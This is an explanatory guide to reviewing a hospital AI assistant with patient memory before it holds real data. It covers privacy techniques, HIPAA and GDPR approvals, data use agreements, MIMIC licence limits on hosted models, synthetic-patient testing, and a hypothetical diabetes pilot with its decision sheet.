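A hospital can also keep the data on its own computers in a secure research environment, where approved researchers log in and staff check every result before it leaves. The records can then stay detailed, because few people see them and the system logs what those people do. Wen and Li are taking a similar approach by withholding their interviews and building a hosted service where other researchers can run tests.

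Using a secure room is slow and needs staff. It also restricts researchers who want to combine data from several hospitals or use outside AI tools. A model trained inside the room needs a separate check before anyone takes it out, because it may have memorised records. An approved researcher could also still recognise a neighbour in the data.

If people outside the hospital need only totals, the hospital can publish statistics with differential privacy. It adds random noise to each count, typically of size 1/ε. With an ε of 1, the noise is within 3 of zero about 95% of the time. That hardly affects a count of 3,125 women, but it makes a count of ten patients with a rare disease unreliable. Each further question about the same patients weakens the privacy guarantee. To answer ten questions with a total ε of 1, the hospital could give each an ε of 0.1, and the noise would usually be within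 30 of zero.

Differential privacy is much less suited to releasing whole histories. When Miranda and colleagues applied it to Dutch intensive care notes, the text became most useful for recognising drugs and disorders at an ε of around 512, at which the mathematical privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. A hospital can use it to publish how many patients on lithium develop kidney problems, but not to give researchers the order of events in Dana's year.

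## Reviewing the system before real patient data is used

An assistant for a hospital's own patients has to match glucose readings to the right person, so using coarser details or noisy statistics doesn't help. Before any real record goes in, the hospital has to decide whether the system is fit to hold identifiable data. This requires several decisions by different people, each of whom needs the power to stop the project.

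### The order of review

| Step | Who decides | Document | What stops the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose | The clinician who will own the system, with the privacy officer | One page on the benefit, the users and the data needed | Nobody can say what memory adds |
| 2. Test with synthetic patients | A tester who doesn't work for the supplier | Test report | One patient's data reaches another, or deleted facts return |
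| 3. Classify the work | The ethics board's office | Written decision: care, quality improvement or research | The purpose is too vague to classify |
| 4. Get approval | An ethics or privacy board; in Europe and the UK, also management, advised by the data protection officer | Approval letter, waiver or impact assessment | The project can't meet a condition |
| 5. Sign contracts | The hospital's lawyers | BAA, plus a data use agreement if needed | Some store of patient data falls outside the contract |
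| 6. Assess security | The head of information security | Risk analysis | A serious risk has no fix |
| 7. Run a small pilot | The owner | Pilot plan and results | Any trigger the plan set in advance |
| 8. Widen use | A committee that the owner doesn't chair | Signed decision sheet | The evidence misses a threshold |

Testing with synthetic patients comes early because it exposes no real patient's data and gives the boards test results to judge as well as the supplier's marketing material. If the hospital tests only after signing the contract, it has already paid and has a reason to accept a poor result.

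A review like this can take months, and in the meantime patients go without help and some staff will paste notes into consumer chatbots. Liu and Liu suggest matching the scrutiny to how severe and urgent the medical problem is, whether harm can be reversed, how readily users can act on the advice, and how many people use the system. They describe their framework as partly anticipatory, and nobody has shown that it prevents harm. The idea is still sensible, since an assistant that remembers which entrance a patient uses needs much less review than one that discusses insulin.

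### Care, quality improvement or research

HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Using the assistant to answer a patient's question about her glucose is care. Checking whether the clinic gets fewer phone calls after adopting the assistant is normally quality improvement, which HIPAA treats as part of the clinic's operations. Randomly giving half the patients an assistant without memory, to learn whether memory helps people with diabetes in general, is research.

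One project can include all three, and its team has an interest in choosing the label with the least paperwork, so the ethics board's office should decide. An intention to publish doesn't determine which label applies, since hospitals also publish accounts of quality improvement.

A British case shows what can go wrong when a hospital treats software testing as patient care. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, began giving the AI company DeepMind records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The trust said this was direct care. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law, partly because patients would not have expected this use of their records and the trust had not justified using so many. The trust and DeepMind could have done much of the testing with made-up patient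 records.

### Which approval applies

| Approval | When it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics board (IRB) approval | Research on people that is federally funded, regulated by the FDA or covered by hospital policy | Whether the contract and security are adequate |
| Patient's authorization | Research that uses PHI, when researchers can ask the patients | Uses the form doesn't describe |
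| Waiver of authorization | Research that uses PHI, when asking isn't practicable | Care, and any later study |
| Limited data set with a data use agreement | Research, public health or hospital operations that need dates and places but not names | Any use that has to identify the patient |
| Data protection impact assessment | High-risk uses of personal data in Europe and the UK, including care | Whether the use has a legal basis |

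An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that reviews a study's risks to participants and how researchers will obtain consent. A privacy board decides only whether researchers may use PHI without each patient's authorization, a decision an IRB can also make. Research exempt from IRB oversight may still need an authorization or a waiver under HIPAA, as an advisory committee to HHS has pointed out.

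To grant a waiver, the board must find that the study poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, and that researchers could not practicably conduct it without the waiver or without PHI. Minimal risk requires at least a plan to protect the identifiers, a plan to destroy them at the earliest opportunity, and written assurances against reuse. The board's document must name the board, give the date, confirm that the study meets the criteria, describe the PHI, and state whether the review was normal or expedited. The chair, or a member the chair designates, must sign it.

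A waiver suits a study of old records much better than a live assistant. Researchers can easily ask people who log in every week, so they can't easily argue that asking is impracticable. The assistant also has to keep each memory tied to a named patient for as long as that patient uses it, which conflicts with destroying identifiers early. The board should also check the description of the PHI, because a description that lists "glucose results and clinic notes" doesn't cover what the assistant has inferred from them.

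Researchers may also look at PHI to plan a study, for example to count eligible patients, as long as they don't remove any of it from the hospital. Pasting the records into an outside chatbot would probably violate that condition.

University IRBs often add their own requirements. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, for example, tells reviewers to check that a study uses the minimum PHI necessary and has a suitable information security plan (*IRB Approval Criteria Guidance*). If an assistant's advice makes it a medical device, FDA rules may also apply to the study. Under FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023), an IRB can waive consent for such studies only if they pose minimal risk and include safeguards, conditions that would be hard to meet in a study of insulin advice.

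### Limited data sets and data use agreements

To create a limited data set, a hospital removes 16 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers and record numbers. According to the eCFR, it may keep the town, state and full ZIP code. The list of removals doesn't include exact dates or Safe Harbor's catch-all for other unique characteristics. Dana's town, the dates of her lithium tests and the number of her bus route could therefore stay.

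The result is still PHI, so the recipient must sign a data use agreement that states the permitted uses and who may have the data. The recipient must also promise to safeguard the data, report any unpermitted use it discovers, hold its subcontractors to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations and can't end them, it must stop sending data and report the problem to HHS.

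These promises protect patients less when the recipient already knows a lot about them. The University of Chicago's medical centre gave Google records that included exact dates and doctors' notes, under an agreement that barred re-identification. A patient sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the records with its own data. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he had not shown that anyone had been identified or harmed, so it did not decide whether the arrangement was safe.

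A data use agreement also can't replace a BAA for a company that runs the assistant, because the company has to handle identifiable data. HHS allows a hospital to combine the two agreements when, for example, one company both runs the assistant and receives a limited data set for research.

### Impact assessments in Europe and the UK

The GDPR requires an organisation to complete a data protection impact assessment before starting any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The regulation lists large-scale use of health data as an example. In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to patients and set out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the regulator before it begins processing. The UK has kept this duty.

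The duty still applies if the hospital calls the project "care", although in the United States that label would remove the need for an IRB. For an assistant with memory, the hard part is usually showing that the memory is necessary. The hospital has to explain, for example, why the assistant should remember a conversation about a patient's divorce when a list of her medicines and recent results might serve her nearly as well.

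NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives health organisations a template assessment for Microsoft's office assistant and suggests separate assessments for particular uses. It warns that language models can acquire new functions unintentionally, and that Copilot may show staff files they should never have been able to open. It also explains that Copilot keeps prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, which could easily be left off a list of clinical systems.

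In its Copilot guidance, which covers only office work, NHS England says that Copilot should not access patient record systems and must not inform treatment decisions. A hospital therefore can't cite the guidance to justify an assistant that retains patient information. The web page has had no updates since 31 March 2026 because NHS England is retiring the site.

### Why a hosted model may be off limits for de-identified data

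HIPAA doesn't restrict data that meets its standard for de-identification, but a contract can. One example is MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that researchers use to train and test medical software. PhysioNet, a data service run from MIT, distributes it to people who have completed training in research ethics and signed an agreement. Under the licence from PhysioNet (2026), they must not try to identify anyone, share their access, or use the data for anything except lawful scientific research. They must also report any identifying details they find.

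PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) confirms that the MIMIC data use agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties, including companies that run hosted models, through an API or an online platform. PhysioNet strongly recommends using models that researchers run themselves.

The same notice also sets conditions for using cloud services, which is hard to reconcile with the prohibition. Researchers must verify that the service doesn't retain the data, train on it or allow human review of it. PhysioNet warns that a service advertising "zero data retention" may still fall short because of logging or caching, and tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they can't fully verify. Few outsiders can verify how a company caches data, so it is safest to assume that an ordinary account is not allowed.

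PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) is still online and easy to mistake for the current rule. It points researchers to particular services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. The 2025 notice doesn't endorse any service, and PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) shows no newer rule on language models up to 21 November.

Burkin's study of de-identification tools is a good example of how to comply. Every model that read the MIMIC notes ran on one local workstation. Burkin also used an AI coding assistant to write the software, a tool many teams would forget to check even if they checked the model that analyses the notes. Burkin gave the assistant only counts and rates, and used invented examples to describe missed identifiers. At first, only instructions kept the assistant from reading the notes. A later audit of its logs found no note text, and its settings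 now block access as well.

A tool approved for identifiable patient data may not be approved for de-identified data from another source. According to Columbia University's *Attestation Language*, staff may enter identifiable patient data into AI tools on an approved list. A researcher there still can't assume that de-identified MIMIC notes may go into the same tool, because the university can approve it for its own patients' records, but PhysioNet sets the terms for MIMIC.

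Consent forms, research funders or partner hospitals can place similar limits on a hospital's own de-identified notes, and mixing types of data adds more. *Data Access and Governance* describes a researcher who sends de-identified notes, trainee evaluations and administrative emails through one company's API and calls the result compliant because no single type of data was explicitly prohibited. The paper points out that the combination falls under four sets of rules and may make people easier to identify.

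### What synthetic patients can and cannot reveal

Synthetic patients are most useful when each has a fact that no other patient could have. If patient 17 is allergic to an invented brand of sticking plaster and that brand appears in patient 18's conversation, the tester knows that the assistant has mixed them up, and no grader has to judge whether the answer contained private information. The same method can test whether deleted information reappears, and whether the assistant reveals information to staff with the wrong role or relatives whose access has ended.

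The test set should include cases that cause software to fail, such as two patients with the same name and birth year, a mother and daughter who share an email address, a patient whose carer types for him, and a patient whose record the hospital has mistakenly merged with another. Testing these cases with invented patients lets reviewers find failures without endangering real ones.

Invented records are too tidy, however. Yoon and colleagues' health memory system recognises 18 names for a fasting glucose test, taken partly from the labels that 16 screening centres use. A team writing its own test patients would probably think of two or three. Only the system's real records could show how often it lacked the information to interpret a result. About a third of 16,122 test results in its record store had no reference range.

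A pattern in synthetic data may also reflect only what its writers expected. Yoon and colleagues report that eight of nine nights of sleep recorded in one trial were bad, and conclude that people mention sleep mainly when it goes wrong. That is plausible, and people with diabetes may well mention their glucose readings mainly when they are high. But all the users in the paper were synthetic, so the figure can't show how real people behave. Results from real users exist, but the company can't publish them for privacy reasons. A hospital could ask to see a summary under a confidentiality agreement.

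Synthetic data needs different treatment when it comes from a model trained on real records, because the model can memorize an unusual patient's record and reproduce it under a new name. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat anything derived from MIMIC as sensitive and to share it only under the original agreement. The same applies to real notes with fake names. Burkin's discharge summaries use invented names, but other researchers still need their own access to MIMIC to rebuild them.

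A hospital should write its test patient records from scratch, or have a model write them without showing it any real records. If it needs data generated from real patients' records, it should treat that data as protected health information (PHI) until an expert has determined that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

### Contracts and the HIPAA Security Rule

The HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic PHI. It requires hospitals and their business associates to analyse and reduce the risks to that data, control and log access, verify users' identities, train staff, and plan for emergencies. Some safeguards, including encryption, are "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why the safeguard isn't reasonable for it.

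For an assistant with memory, the risk analysis has to cover the saved memories, the profile compiled from them, the search index, the logs and the backups. The index is easy to overlook because it stores text as lists of numbers, but researchers have shown that software can sometimes reconstruct the text from them. The business associate agreement (BAA) should name the same stores, since one that covers "the service" leaves room to dispute whether debugging logs are included.

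HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It has since moved the proposal to its list of long-term actions and delayed the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027 (Higgins and Hafkey, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). These dates are only estimates, and the existing rule still applies (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), reads the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the proposal.

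The proposal would end the "addressable" category. Higgins and Hafkey list other duties, including a technology inventory, a network map, vulnerability scans every six months, and yearly penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Business associates would have to verify in writing each year that they use certain safeguards.

The EHR Association, a trade group for medical record software companies, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The group wants HHS to name specific guidance. In November, it still treated a final rule and a new proposal as equally open possibilities.

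A hospital buying an assistant now can write the inventory, the yearly verification and the penetration test into the contract, so that the supplier must provide them whatever HHS decides. Adding these requirements before signing is much easier than renegotiating the contract later.

HHS finalised a change to the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026. The change gives patients faster access to their records and sets rules for sharing data with apps, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026). Forms and checklists written before then need to be checked against the regulation again, especially if the assistant connects to patients' own apps.

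### A hospital with 5,000 diabetes patients

Suppose a hospital in Ohio wants an assistant that remembers its 5,000 diabetes patients between visits. Ruth Okafor, who runs the diabetes clinic, will own the system. Every name, result and number in this case is hypothetical.

Her first purpose statement is "to improve diabetes care with AI", and the privacy officer sends it back because it would justify collecting anything. Her second is to remind patients of their own treatment plan and tell a nurse when something changes. This requires the patient's diabetes medicines, allergies, two years of glucose and kidney results, and appointment dates, but not therapy notes or the rest of the record.

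The tester then creates 40 synthetic patients. Two share the name Maria Lopez, and the assistant tells one about the other's hypoglycaemia because the software searches everyone's memories before it filters them. Another patient deletes the memory "stopped taking metformin", but her profile still describes her as someone who "tends to skip medication". The supplier restricts each search to one patient and rebuilds the profile after every deletion. The hospital repeats the whole test and finds neither fault.

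The IRB's office divides the project into three parts. Running the assistant is care, counting phone calls to the clinic is quality improvement, and Okafor's planned comparison of patients who have the memory feature with patients who don't is research. The IRB approves the comparison on condition that patients agree to take part, and HIPAA lets the hospital combine that consent with the authorization to use their health information in one form. Patients who decline can still use the assistant. A university that wants to analyse the results will receive a limited data set, because it needs the exact dates of glucose readings.

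The supplier's draft business associate agreement (BAA) covers "chat services". The hospital's lawyers ask where the memories and logs are kept, and learn that a subcontractor keeps debugging logs for 90 days. The final version lists every data store, binds the subcontractor, and gives the supplier 30 days to erase a deleted fact and everything derived from it. The security team then finds that the supplier's engineers share one password for the memory store, so the pilot is delayed three weeks while individual accounts are set up.

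Fifty patients use the assistant for 12 weeks, each having about two conversations a week. Nurses read all 1,200 conversations in 40 hours, at two minutes each, and find no case in which one patient's data reached another. The true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.25%. At that rate, there would be 1,300 leaks a year among the roughly 520,000 conversations expected from all 5,000 patients. An automated test of 30,000 requests with synthetic patients also finds no leaks, which lowers the upper limit to about 52 leaks a year if the synthetic requests resemble real ones.

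The nurses also couldn't keep reading every conversation, because reviewing 520,000 a year would take more than 17,000 hours, the work of nine or ten full-time nurses. The pilot therefore tested an assistant with a safeguard, nurse review of every conversation, that the full service would lack.

Fifty people are also too few to include many unusual cases. If one patient in 100 has a carer who types for them, a random group of 50 has a 60% chance of including no such patient. Okafor had foreseen this and deliberately picked several. One carer, a husband who also has diabetes, mentioned his own insulin dose, and the assistant saved it as his wife's.

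### The decision sheet

The committee receives one page. Its thresholds are illustrative, and another hospital might reasonably choose different ones.

| Question | Evidence required | Illustrative threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one patient's data reach another? | Automated test with synthetic patients | No leaks in 30,000 attempts | None |
| Does deletion work? | Deleted facts and anything derived from them, checked after 35 days | None of 300 returns | None |
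| Are the memories right? | Nurses check 400 memories with patients | Under 1% wrong, and none about a dose | 3 wrong (0.75%), one about a dose |
| Do reviewers notice mistakes? | Errors planted in the conversations they read | At least 18 of 20 found | 18 |
| Does the contract cover every store? | Signed BAA compared with the supplier's system diagram | All stores | All |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
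| Owner | Ruth Okafor, with a named deputy who can also switch memory off |
| Decision | 500 patients for six months, once the dose fault is fixed; not approved for all 5,000 |
| Outside this approval | Patients under 18, advice on changing doses, training on chats, other clinics |
| Stop at once if | Data reaches the wrong person, a deleted fact returns, a wrong dose enters memory, or the supplier can't produce an access log within a day |
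| New model or memory software | Repeat the synthetic tests and the accuracy check |
| New connector | Repeat the review from the purpose statement |
| Changed supplier terms or subcontractor | Repeat the contract and security reviews before the change takes effect |
| Expiry | Approval ends after six months unless the committee renews it |

Only 0.75% of the memories were wrong, which is below the limit, but the error involving the husband's insulin dose fails the second part of the threshold. Despite the low overall error rate, the committee requires the supplier to take doses only from the hospital's medication list and to pass the accuracy check again before anyone new joins. During the next stage, the 500 patients will have about 26,000 conversations. Nurses will read a tenth of them, which will take about 87 hours.

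The hospital also has to decide in advance what stopping the system involves. If a leak occurs, the owner turns off memory. Patients can still ask questions, but the assistant no longer uses what it has stored. The supplier preserves the logs instead of deleting everything straight away, because the hospital needs them as evidence to work out whom it must notify.

### Where reviews fail

The most common mistake is probably treating approval of a pilot as approval of the product. The ethics board approved a pilot with 50 adults, nurses who read every conversation, and one version of the software. A year later, the assistant may have thousands of users, a new model and no nurses reading the conversations, while everyone involved still thinks the board's approval covers it. Giving the approval an expiry date forces someone to review the system again. In September 2025, the Joint Commission,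 which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance that likewise asks hospitals to keep monitoring AI tools after introducing them.

Contracts often leave out logs or memory because the supplier added these features after its lawyers wrote the standard terms. OpenAI's business associate agreement (BAA) for its healthcare workspaces, for instance, excludes one kind of memory by name. Lawyers reviewing a contract can catch such gaps by asking an engineer to trace one fact about a synthetic patient through the system and list everywhere it is stored, then comparing that list with the contract.

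Deletion plans tend to cover what patients typed but omit what the software wrote. Yoon and colleagues state that a user's deletion applies to the typed record, but they don't say whether it also applies to the second copy their system keeps. None of their 271 test scenarios is described as a test of deletion; 54 covered storage, 192 routing, 24 retrieval and one the profile. A hospital should ask for a demonstration of deletion with a synthetic patient, including what happens to a summary based on 30 conversations when the patient deletes one of them.

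Formal review also doesn't cover tools that nobody submits. In September 2024, liver specialists at a hospital in Ontario held an online meeting about their patients. A doctor who had left more than a year earlier was still on the calendar invitation, and his AI transcription software joined the meeting automatically. It then emailed a summary containing patients' details to everyone invited, including others who had left the hospital. Nobody had approved the software or knew it was there. Removing former staff from invitations and blocking unknown participants would have prevented the leak, and both take far less work than reviewing a new assistant.
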